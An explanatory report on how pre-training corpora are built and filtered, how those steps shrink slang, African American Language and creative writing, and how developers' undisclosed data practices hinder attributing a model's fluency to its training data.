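# Undisclosed Pre-training Data and the Explanation of Language Models' Fluency in Slang, Dialect and Creative Writing

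## How a pre-training corpus is made, and what informal and creative language are

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. It learns to predict from a corpus, a collection of text that can run to trillions of words. Models handle slang, dialect, poetry and fiction with uneven skill, and the corpus is the obvious place to look for the reason. But most developers do not publish what their corpus contained, how they filtered it or in what proportions they mixed its parts. Anyone explaining a model's stiff slang or flat verse therefore needs to know what can happen to such text as a corpus is made, and which skills the word "fluency" covers.

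### Training and release

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. A token is the unit of text a model processes, either a word or part of a word. A frequent word is usually one token, while a rare spelling splits into several. If x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of a document, the model assigns each token a probability given the ones before it, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average of −log p. Wording becomes probable in a given context if it often follows that context in the corpus or if the model can generalise to it from similar text, and otherwise stays improbable.

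Pre-training produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences or rewards. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they spent over 90% of their computing on the base model. They trained it first on about 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. People who use a chatbot normally see only the post-trained model.

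Outsiders can examine some models more closely than others. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but its developer may not have published the training data. An open-data model comes with its corpus, or with enough data and code to rebuild it. Ettinger and colleagues call such models "fully open", while Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, call them "open source/reproducible". Islam and Zaman put 14 of the 41 base-model releases they examined in that group and the other 27 in the open-weight group.

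### One forum post on its way into a corpus

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has an unusually well documented corpus, so its figures show how much text each step removes. Suppose that somebody writes this on a music forum:

> ngl dat set last nite was bussin fr fr, dj ate n left no crumbs 😭 whole squad was geekin till like 4am, we outside again nxt wk iykyk...

In plain English, last night's set was excellent, the DJ played flawlessly, the writer's friends were wild with excitement until four in the morning, and they are going out again next week.

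The post first has to be collected. Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots, dated mid-2013 to late 2024. Earlier corpora relied more on named collections. The Pile (2020) combined 22 sources, including books, code, academic papers and conversational data, according to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, connect the later reliance on web crawls with the demand for trillions of tokens. Film subtitles are another source of conversational text, and developers can also license archives that no public crawl contains. The post is lost if the forum requires a login or blocks crawlers, or if the writer posted it after the last snapshot. A blocklist of web addresses, which removed about 1% of the Olmo 3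 pool, can also remove a whole forum because of one word in its name.

A web page arrives as HTML code that mixes the post with menus, advertisements and buttons, and an extractor has to separate out the writing. In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared extractors' output with human annotations on 7,887 pages, scoring the overlap in five-word sequences. Two common tools, Resiliparse and Trafilatura, scored 0.53 and 0.58 out of 1 on forum and question-and-answer pages, below their averages of 0.62 and 0.64. A small language model trained for the job scored 0.77. In *WCXB* (2026), a different benchmark, leading tools scored between 0.52 and 0.79 on forum pages.

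The choice of extractor also affects which pages survive filtering. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three extractors over the same crawl and applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived, 61% did so with only one extractor. One of the three, jusText, sorts the blocks of a page by length, link density and share of very common words. The invented post is short and has few such words, so jusText could well discard it as clutter and keep the moderator's paragraph above it.

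The next step is language identification, in which a small classifier scores how likely a page is to be in English and the developer sets a cut-off. Ettinger and colleagues and *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) both use 0.65, while Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose 0.5 in *CuraWeb*. Spellings like "dat", "nite" and "nxt wk" may lower the score, so a page full of them could pass one developer's cut-off and fail another's.

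Filters, the rules or classifiers that decide which documents stay, remove much more. Many developers share a set of rules first written for Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model. According to *DeGenTWeb* (2026), these rules remove a page if it has fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, if its median word has fewer than three letters or more than ten, or if it has more than one symbol for every ten words. They also remove a page that contains fewer than two of the eight words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". The invented post fails two of these rules, because it has only 28 words and none of the eight. It fails the second only because of its spelling. With "that" for "dat" and "and" for "n", it would contain exactly two of the required words.

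These rules apply to whole pages, though, and a post rarely has a page to itself. In a long thread, the neighbouring posts supply the missing words, so the slang passes the filter too. The page fails if the thread has no replies or if the extractor kept only the one post. More pages fail because they are too short than because they lack the required words. When *FLUX* (2026) applied the Gopher rules to a sample of one crawl, the rules removed 12.6 million pages, including 9 million with too few words and 0.4 million with too few of the required ones.

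The corresponding losses for Olmo 3 were:

| Step | Documents removed (billions) | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked web addresses | 2.3 | 0.9% |
| Length rules | 103.4 | 40.4% |
| Symbol rules | 56.5 | 22.1% |
| Repetition within a page | 32.1 | 12.5% |
| Line-by-line cleaning | 7.1 | 2.8% |
| English only | 6.2 | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | 9.3 | 3.7% |

The English check appears to remove little text only because it ran late, after other rules had already removed most of the pool. In *FLUX* it ran early and removed 81% of all tokens. The sentence rules discard any page with fewer than five sentences, which can exclude writing by people who don't use full stops.

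Developers can set quite different thresholds. Li, Zhou and colleagues calculated that the usual rules would keep 32.6% of their documents, and wrote looser ones that kept 87.3%. They lowered the minimum length to 25 words and dropped both the requirement for certain words and the rule against ellipses, so the invented post would pass on these points. They loosened the rules to keep technical writing. Documents labelled as mathematics, science or code skip the rules altogether, an exemption that chat and verse don't get.

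Many pipelines add a classifier that scores a text's quality by its resemblance to examples the developer has picked or by criteria the developer has written down. Ettinger and colleagues picked conversations with AI assistants and forum answers that explain things simply, and contrasted them with ordinary web pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists grammatical correctness and coherence among its criteria, and a grader that takes standard English as the norm would give the post a lower score for grammar. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes deliberately keeping some medium- and lower-quality text for variety.

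Web archives hold many copies of the same text, so the next step is to remove duplicates. In Olmo 3, exact copies made up 67% of what remained after filtering. The team removed these, along with near-copies and repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which reduced 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The invented post, at about 140 characters, is too short to be removed as a repeated passage, but its whole thread may be removed if there is a newer, near-identical copy. Deduplication also removes some evidence of popularity. A song lyric that appears on a thousand sites may be reduced to a single copy, while a slang word that a thousand people use in their own sentences still appears a thousand times.

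The data mix determines how often the model sees each part of the remaining text. Web pages supplied 76.1% of the tokens in the main Olmo 3 mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%, with mathematics and Wikipedia making up most of the rest. Novels, subtitles and forums have no category of their own, so any that the mix contains came mostly from the web pages. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, developers weight the mix toward Wikipedia, books and other curated sources. But Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04% of the Olmo 3 mix, so general descriptions like this one are a poor guide to any one model.

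Ettinger and colleagues found their proportions by training many very small models on different mixes, testing each on a set of benchmarks, and using the results to predict the best mix. This method tends to reduce the share of text that does not help with the benchmarks. In a cleaned web corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled by format, comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the text and creative writing 1.9%. In a mix tuned to two question-answering benchmarks, the shares were 6.2% and 0.3%. The invented post could therefore pass every filter and still have less weight in the final mix than it did in the pool.

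The last ingredient is synthetic text, which is written by other language models. *DataOrchestra* (2026) describes cleaning and synthesizing data with language models as common practice. *Recycling the Web* (2025) mixed rewritten and original web text in equal parts, and the corpus of *K2-V2* (2025) includes roughly 950 billion words of generated questions and answers. The Olmo 3 team took posts and comments from academically relevant sections of Reddit and had a model rewrite them as multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the later 100-billion-token stage. A music forum would probably not qualify, and if it did, the rewriting might keep the fact that a DJ played well but would probably drop the word "bussin".

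### Informal and creative language

Informal language includes several things that the post does not distinguish. Slang is informal vocabulary that signals a group, place or time. A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or community and has its own regular grammar and pronunciation. One example is African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many African Americans speak. Chat spelling, such as "nxt wk", changes only the written form. New words can come from slang, dialects, chat spelling, trade or technology. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation, such as chat, legal prose or verse, and most people switch between several in a day.

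Slang is hard to capture partly because it is short-lived. A corpus contains no text written after its training cutoff, so it lacks slang coined later. Slang also means different things to different groups. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Informal Language Processing*, give the example of "blazing", which expresses excellence in the United States and anger in Britain. A corpus with far more American than British text will bias a model toward the American sense, however often the word occurs.

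In *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, Wu and Sun (2025) distinguish coinage, which is making a new word such as "lambortini", from reuse, which is giving an existing word a new sense. A simple count is enough to find how often a distinctive coinage occurs in a corpus, but it reveals very little about "ate" as praise for a DJ, because nearly every "ate" concerns food.

Creative language, which covers verse, fiction and wordplay, poses almost the opposite difficulty. Pre-training makes common continuations probable, but a writer often wants an uncommon one. A metaphor that everybody uses is a cliché, and a pun needs a word that fits two contexts. Creative text can also fail the rules in *DeGenTWeb* because of its form. A haiku falls far short of the 50-word minimum, and a lyric fails if repeated lines, such as a chorus, account for more than 30% of its characters.

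Corpus labels capture all this only roughly. Wettig and colleagues' format labels put short stories, novel chapters, poems and song lyrics into one class. They also merge comment sections with discussion forums, because the labelling models could not confidently tell the two apart. Both classes describe a document's format rather than its language. Many forum threads are in standard English, and a lot of slang appears in personal blogs, which made up 22.9% of the same corpus.

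### Understanding, production and originality

"Fluency" can refer to three different abilities. The first is understanding an expression's meaning and tone in context, for example that "left no crumbs" is praise. The second is using the expression in a way that people who use it would find natural, which requires a sense of who says it, to whom and when. The third is originality, which means producing a new expression, image or joke that people find apt and that the model has not copied.

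A test of understanding, natural use or originality is weak evidence about the other two. Sun and colleagues tested understanding by asking models to detect slang in film subtitles and identify where it came from. Wu and Sun had models invent slang terms with definitions and example sentences, then compared these with entries in a human slang dictionary, which bears on production and originality. In verse, a model might paraphrase a sonnet correctly and write one that scans, yet never produce a memorable line. The three abilities probably also require different training data. A few clear explanations of a slang term may be enough for understanding, while natural use should require many examples from people who use the term. It is much less clear how much data originality requires, or what kind.

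A model might misread the forum post, or answer it in slang that nobody would use, for several reasons. The expressions may never have entered the corpus, a filter may have removed them, or the data mix may have made them rare. The corpus may also have held plenty of examples that the model was too small to learn from, or post-training may have pushed the model toward polite standard English. These cases can look identical to someone talking with the finished model. Attribution means establishing which training data caused an ability, a gap or an output, and it requires evidence that distinguishes between such cases.

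## What developers leave undisclosed, and which explanations that rules out

For most models, outsiders lack the evidence to tell whether stiff slang comes from filtering of the pre-training data or from post-training.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies since 2023 on what they publish about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to acceptable use policies. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024.

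Part of that fall comes from a harder test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The Index team wrote reports for six companies that had not agreed, and these scored about half as high as the reports companies wrote themselves. But some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

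The low scores on data are harder to attribute to the Index's method, because companies have done badly on this topic in every edition. Five indicators cover the properties of the data: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether an outside party has access to it, and whether anyone could rebuild it. Companies met 15% of these on average, the lowest result in the Index. Eight of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, met none. Companies averaged 31% on the indicators for how they acquired their data.

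The Index covers one model per company and does not separate pre-training from later stages. Islam and Zaman looked at pre-training alone, and at successive releases. They applied 24 of the Index's indicators to 41 releases from 17 model families, all found by the end of August 2026. ChatGPT extracted the evidence and proposed scores. One author then checked every score against the developers' documents, and the other rechecked them all. A release earned a point for an indicator only if its documents met the whole requirement. An earlier report counted only if the developer had stated that it still applied.

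Open-weight releases averaged 5.19 out of 24 and open-data releases 16.07. The best open-weight release scored 10 and the worst open-data release 14. This gap follows partly from the definitions, since publishing code and data both puts a release in the open-data group and earns it points. Across the 41 releases, developers gave the size of the corpus for 37, but met the requirement on domain composition for only three and on language composition for only two.

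Domain composition, the shares of different kinds of source such as news, social media or code, is the closest of the 24 indicators to covering slang or fiction. Only Olmo 3 and two versions of K2, all open-data models, met it. Olmo 3's categories are too coarse to show forums or novels, and K2's may be too. The language indicator covers the balance between languages such as English and French, so a developer could meet it in full without publishing anything about AAL or Scottish English.

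A model can score zero in this audit even when the answer can be found. Olmo 3 scored zero on language composition because its developer did not report the proportions in the required form, but anyone can download the corpus and count. The sample favours well-documented models, because a release normally needed a technical report to be included. The second author saw the first author's decisions, so the audit has no independent measure of the scoring's reliability.

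The larger limit is that the audit's 41 models are all downloadable, so it leaves out the closed models behind the most popular chatbots. The Index assessed the versions that companies offered in May 2025. Well-documented models also tend to be less well known. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

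### The Llama releases

Newer models are not reliably better documented than older ones. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases and found that the documentation score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. The score for Meta's Llama family fell and then partly recovered, but Meta kept disclosing less of one kind of information.

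| | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Seven, by name | "Publicly available" | No list by name |
| Proportions | A share for each source | None | Four broad categories |
| Acquisition indicators met (of 7) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Processing indicators met (of 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total score (of 24) | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* each source's share of Llama 1's training, its size on disk and the number of passes over it. They noted that most other developers used private or undocumented data, and quoted the label "Social media conversations" as an example. Books made up 4.5% of Llama 1's 1.4 trillion training tokens, or about 63 billion, which came from a little over two passes through the same 28 billion tokens.

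The Llama 1 team used such figures to explain why their largest model scored a few points below two rival models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. They suggested that it was trained on too few books and academic papers, 177 gigabytes in all, while the rivals were trained on up to two terabytes of books. This is a hypothesis, since the rivals differed in other ways too, but it rests on published quantities and another team could test it.

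Even this disclosure left a gap about filtering. *Dolma* (2024), which collects what is known about several corpora, describes two quality filters on Llama 1's web pages. One scored how closely a page's language resembled Wikipedia's, and the other discarded pages unlike those that Wikipedia cites as references. A music forum would probably do badly on both. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an attempt to rebuild the corpus from the published account. The team discarded pages that scored below 0.25 on a classifier of this kind, which brought its web data to about the same size as Meta's. Filters that keep the same amount of text can still keep different pages, so the similar size is weak evidence of how much slang the original contained.

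*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), published five months after Llama 1, describes its corpus only as a new mix of data from publicly available sources. The developers sampled the most factual sources more heavily and tried to remove data from sites with a lot of personal information. Both choices could well have reduced the share of informal text, because people share personal details on the forums and blogs where they also write slang, and a developer looking for facts has little reason to favour a music forum. But the paper doesn't name the favoured sources or the removed sites, and it gives no amounts.

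The processing score recovered with Llama 3.1 because Meta gave a fuller account of how it had cleaned the data, but the company still did not name its sources. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) records the mix Meta published: roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. A novel, a forum thread and an encyclopedia article could all count as general knowledge. Meta therefore disclosed more about how it processed the data for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 1, but less about which texts the data included.

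OpenAI's descriptions of its training data became less detailed earlier. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research, lists what the company disclosed about each model. For GPT-2, OpenAI described about eight million web pages linked from Reddit. For GPT-3, it listed a filtered Common Crawl, a second set of linked pages, two book collections and Wikipedia. For GPT-4, it mentioned only licensed, created and publicly available data, with no breakdown.

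### The reasons for secrecy

Companies most often justify withholding information by citing competition. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Wan and colleagues recorded Anthropic's answer that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects the company's competitive advantage and intellectual property. This argument has some merit. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data, and a rival who could copy that processing would save the money. Yet IBM met every Index indicator on data and computing, and it still sells its models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it. IBM's example is weaker evidence about companies that compete to build the most capable models, since they may have more to lose. Even for them, the argument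 is stronger for a classifier's code, which would help a competitor a great deal, than for the percentage of forum pages the classifier removed, which would help much less.

xAI has made the same argument in legal form, claiming trade secrecy in a lawsuit against California's law on training data. Google also claimed trade secrecy in its answers to the Index, mainly those about computing and model design. It argued that exact figures, combined with a summary of the training data, could let others work out its methods. That is plausible for a complete set of exact figures, but much less so for one rounded figure for the share of fiction or dialogue in the data.

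Google gave a different reason for not disclosing the training data itself. It cited the risk of poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful text where a developer will collect it. An attacker would benefit from knowing which small, editable sites a company crawls regularly. But knowing what share of the data each type of text makes up would help an attacker little, and naming a finished crawl is dangerous only if the developer returns to the same sites.

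Copyright probably explains more of this nondisclosure than companies' own answers suggest. Wan and colleagues point out that lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data. Llama 1's named sources included Books3, a collection of pirated books in The Pile. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that The Pile later went offline after criticism of its copyrighted contents. It also reports a ruling that fair use did not cover Anthropic's use of pirated books, although books the company had paid for would have raised no problem. Anthropic settled that case for $1.5 billion.

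Meta's disclosures about successive Llama models fit a fear of lawsuits better than a fear of competitors. A company worried about imitators would hide its filters and could safely name sources such as Wikipedia, but Meta eventually described its filters and left out the names of its sources. This is an inference, and Islam and Zaman warn that their audit cannot show that any developer withheld information deliberately. Fear of lawsuits also explains secrecy without justifying it, particularly where the undisclosed use was unlawful, and it gives no reason to hide a training cutoff or how much text a filter removed. A list of book titles is legally risky to disclose, and a large share of recent fiction might be too, because people would ask where the novels came from. The Common Pile, which replaced The Pile, avoids this risk by using only public domain and openly licensed text. Such a corpus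 is safe to publish but probably contains few recent novels.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold the text itself, which can include names, addresses and private quarrels from old posts, but it doesn't justify withholding totals, because the share of forum posts in a corpus identifies nobody. If a question can't be answered without the text, a developer could let an outside researcher inspect it under confidentiality. The Index has an indicator for access by an independent party, but Islam and Zaman could not award it to any of the 41 releases they assessed.

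### Attribution as a counterfactual

To attribute an ability to some part of the training data is to claim that the ability would be different if that part had been absent and all else had been equal. Let D be the corpus, S the part in question, such as all forum posts, and A(D) the score on a slang test of a model trained on D. The effect of S is then

A(D) − A(D without S).

"All else equal" means the same model size, length of training and post-training. Removing the forum posts shortens the corpus, so keeping the length of training the same requires replacement text. The choice of text matters because film subtitles would make up for the loss better than computer code would. Two training runs on identical data can also give slightly different scores, so a careful comparison averages several runs.

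Finding a word in the corpus does not establish attribution under this definition. If the model can learn what "left no crumbs" means from either forums or personal blogs, removing only one might have no effect, although removing both would. The direct test is to retrain the model without S, which outsiders can do only if they have the corpus. Otherwise, they have to reason from what the developer has published, and can easily go wrong, as a simple example shows.

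Suppose that informal text is 2% of a web crawl, and that a filter keeps 10% of it and 30% of everything else. The filter keeps 0.2% of the crawl as informal text (0.02 × 0.10) and 29.4% as other text (0.98 × 0.30). Informal text therefore ends up as 0.2 / 29.6, or about 0.68%, of the corpus. Now suppose that a different crawl contained only 0.68% informal text to begin with, and that its filter treated all text alike. The result is the same. With a final corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the two cases look like this:

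| | Uneven filter | Scarce text |
|---|---|---|
| Informal share of the crawl | 2% | 0.68% |
| Informal text kept | 10% | 29.6% |
| Other text kept | 30% | 29.6% |
| Informal share of the corpus | 0.68% | 0.68% |
| Informal tokens in the corpus | 68 billion | 68 billion |
| Informal tokens discarded | 608 billion | 161 billion |

Models trained on the two corpora could be equally poor at slang, but their developers should respond differently. In the first case, a filter that kept 30% of informal text would bring the share back to 2%. In the second, the filter has no bias to correct. The developer could still exempt informal text from filtering, but that would recover only about a quarter as many tokens as it would in the first case. Beyond that, they would have to collect such text elsewhere or show the model the same text more often.

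The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the ratio of informal to other text:

odds in the corpus = odds in the crawl × (retention rate of informal text ÷ retention rate of other text).

In the first case, the odds start at 2 to 98 and the ratio of retention rates is one third. Calculating that ratio requires the odds both before and after filtering, but for most models developers don't disclose even the final share.

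The 0.68% share amounts to 68 billion tokens, roughly the length of half a million novels. If a slang expression occurred once in every million of those tokens, it would appear 68,000 times. It may therefore be a mistake to infer from a small percentage that scarcity explains a model's poor slang. The amount of text also depends on the corpus's total size. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* gives a typical range for training corpora of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, so the same share could be about 1.4 billion tokens in one model's corpus and about 135 billion in another's.

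### What each missing fact rules out

If a developer does not name its sources, nobody can tell whether a community's writing was absent or merely rare. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit posts linked to, so the model could have learned Reddit's slang only if those pages contained it. GPT-4's "licensed" data may or may not have included a private archive of chat messages. A user who finds that GPT-4 knows an obscure expression therefore cannot tell whether it learned the expression from public web pages or from data OpenAI had bought.

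Retention rates would distinguish the two cases in the worked example, but none of the audit's 24 indicators requires developers to report them. A developer can earn all three processing points by describing its methods, their purposes and how it carried them out, without reporting how much of each kind of text it removed. Llama 1 earned all three, even though *RedPajama* had to choose its own cut-off. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) makes a related criticism of dataset transparency laws, which require summaries of a dataset's contents but not disclosure of the practices and standards that shaped it.

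When a developer doesn't disclose its data mix, outsiders can't rule out that it collected plenty of dialogue or verse but gave it very little weight. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* looked for the data proportions for several open-weight models. It found token counts for Gemma 2 (8 trillion) and Qwen2.5 (18 trillion) but no exact proportions, and it found no details of the mix for Aya Expanse. If one of these models writes better dialogue than another, the cause could be the mix, the size of the corpus or the design of the model.

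Information about duplicates in the training data matters most for claims of originality. A model that produces a striking line of verse may have learned from many poems, or it may have been trained on a few poems so often that it can repeat parts of them. Llama 1's developers removed books that overlapped by more than 90% and then trained the model on the rest for 2.23 passes. This makes heavy repetition somewhat less likely, but a poem that appeared in fifty different anthologies could still have remained in the data fifty times. For a model with no such published figures, an outsider who cannot find the line elsewhere still has no good grounds for calling it new.

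Developers are more open about training cutoffs. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge, gives October 2023 for GPT-4o and December 2023 for Llama 3.3, but found no detailed composition for either. A cutoff rules out the training data as the source of words coined later, but it reveals much less about words coined shortly before. Llama 1's Common Crawl pages dated from 2017 to 2020, while its copy of Wikipedia dated from the summer of 2022. Its training data could therefore have included an encyclopedia's explanation of a word coined in 2021 but hardly any examples of people using it. The model might then define the word correctly but use it badly, and a single published cutoff would not show why.

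When a corpus includes synthetic text, it is unclear whether the model learned its language from people or from an older model. Slang that sounds slightly wrong could come from too few human examples or from too many examples of an older model's imitation of slang. Developers would need to add data to fix the first problem and remove data to fix the second. The Index has two indicators on the sources and purpose of synthetic data, but Islam and Zaman did not include them in the 24 they audited, so their audit shows little about how often developers disclose it. An older model can also influence a corpus without writing any of it. Qwen2.5's developers used an earlier assistant model to adjust the balance between subject areas and did not publish the resulting balance.

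Finally, post-training data, rather than pre-training data, may explain how a model handles slang. Touvron and colleagues printed two example answers in their account of Llama 2's fine-tuning. One is a rhyming list of the first ten chemical elements. The other is a refusal to insult a user with swear words, because vulgar language is "never acceptable". A model trained on many such refusals may avoid coarse slang even if its pre-training corpus contained a lot of it. Because Meta released both the base model and the chat model, an outsider can give them the same slang and see whether any difficulty with it appears only after post-training. Outsiders can't make that comparison for GPT-4, because the public got only the finished assistant. *Chasing Shadows* lists the size of GPT-4's post-training data as undisclosed too.

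## How filtering removes and reshapes informal text

Researchers have measured how some public filters treat informal text in public corpora. Most of this work concerns African American Language (AAL), because a program exists that labels documents as AAL, though it makes many mistakes. Far fewer measurements exist for slang in general or for verse.

### Word blocklists

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes every document that contains a listed word, whatever the context. The best-studied blocklist was used to filter C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The list includes "porn", "sex" and several slurs, and was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions.

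Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They grouped a sample of 100,000 discarded documents by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

They also labelled each document with its most probable variety of English, using a program from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). That paper matched millions of tweets to census data on the neighbourhoods they came from and estimated which words are associated with each population. The program therefore judges a document by its vocabulary and ignores its grammar. By these labels, the blocklist removed 42% of AAL documents and 32% of Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 6.2% of white-aligned ones. Part of the reason is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers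 have reclaimed, and the filter treats their use of it like anyone else's, even though the meaning differs.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the count with the same program. The blocklist removed 37% of AAL-labelled documents (from 447,032 to 280,604) and about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million). An AAL-labelled document was therefore about two thirds as likely as any other to survive. But AAL-labelled documents made up only 0.11% of the corpus before the blocklist and 0.08% after it, so most of their scarcity has another cause. C4's other rules had already reduced 1.1 billion English documents to 395 million, and neither team counted AAL in the original 1.1 billion.

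The blocklist also changed which kind of AAL remained. Before filtering, the feature that Deas and colleagues detected most often was the omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running". This omission was far less common in the documents the blocklist kept. The blocklist did not block respellings such as "fuk" or words censored with asterisks.

The invented forum post from the beginning would probably pass a blocklist, but the page it appears on might not. If one post in a hundred contains a listed word, a thread of 100 posts has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the filter then discards the whole thread. Longer threads are therefore less likely to pass a blocklist, although they are more likely to pass the Gopher rule on common words.

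### Language identification and toxicity scores

A language identifier learns from labelled samples which letter sequences and words are typical of each language, so it can misclassify English with unfamiliar spellings as another language. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) found that langid.py, a popular identifier, classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

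They then ran four identifiers on 20,000 tweets, half with vocabulary typical of African American neighbourhoods and half with vocabulary typical of white ones. Nearly all the tweets were in English, and the table gives the percentage that each identifier recognised as English.

| Identifier | AAL-like, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | AAL-like, over 15 words | White-aligned, over 15 words |
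|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Twitter | 54.0 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 95.1 |

The gap nearly closes for longer tweets, so it may matter less in practice, because developers usually apply identifiers to whole pages. But C4's makers kept a page only if their identifier gave it at least a 99% probability of being in English, which removed even pages it rated as probably English.

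*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose creators had written an "about" page, used those descriptions to group the sites by topic, place and occupation, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. fastText, the language identifier that most developers use, gave its highest scores to blogs. If a developer kept only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, 22% of the blog pages would remain. Online shops scored low because their pages consist largely of product names. Pages from Asia also scored low, partly because many of them mix English with another language. One language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe.

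For full pages, then, language identification seems more likely to remove writing that switches between languages than writing in casual English. However, Lucy and colleagues had already excluded pages that scored below 0.5 on fastText, so their sample lacks the pages with the least standard spelling.

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have marked as abusive or harmless, then estimates the probability that a new text is abusive. The developer discards text above a chosen score. Unlike a blocklist, such a classifier can take context into account, but it also picks up the prejudices of the people who marked the comments. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that the scores of Perspective, a popular hate-speech detector, match the views of annotators who tend to perceive African American dialects as more toxic. *How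 AI Fails* (2025) describes this bias against African American Language as well documented. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), the same problem affects writing about minorities as well as writing by them.

### Quality classifiers

To build a quality classifier, a developer trains it on equal amounts of ordinary crawl text and text from a reference set, the examples considered good, so that it learns to tell them apart. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier of this kind would assign to a document x:

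s(x) = p_ref(x) ÷ (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x)).

Here p_ref(x) is the probability of the document under the reference set and p_crawl(x) is its probability under the crawl. The developer ranks all documents by s(x) and keeps the top fraction, such as 10%. Some developers, including OpenAI for GPT-3, instead sampled documents with a probability that depended on the score, so a few low-scoring ones were kept.

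The ranking depends only on the ratio p_ref ÷ p_crawl. A page therefore needs to be more typical of the reference set than of the web, which has an awkward consequence for informal text. Suppose that a classifier can recognise only three kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share of crawl | Share of reference set | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and encyclopedia articles | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 0.78 |
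| Informal text | 2% | 2% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Everything else | 78% | 28% | 0.36 | 0.26 |

If the developer keeps the highest-scoring 10% of the crawl, all of it will be news and encyclopedia articles. Informal text disappears even though it makes up the same share of the reference set as of the crawl. It would have to make up 7% of the reference set to score as high as the articles, so adding a few forum threads to that set may not change which documents are kept.

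Nait Saada and colleagues found a related effect in trained models. As they kept a smaller fraction of the text the classifier scored highest, their models generally did better on school science questions but often became worse at predicting the reference text itself. The classifier had favoured the parts of the reference set that least resembled the web. They conclude that its scores mainly capture similarity of style and subject rather than quality in any broader sense.

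Gururangan and colleagues examined which writing such a classifier scores highly. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's published description, with Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit as the reference set, and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. In opinion pieces, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 percentage points, and each doubling of length raised it by about 9. At that rate, a 100-word piece would score about 26 points below an otherwise similar 800-word piece. Both effects would lower the scores of chat messages, which are short and full of "I" and "you".

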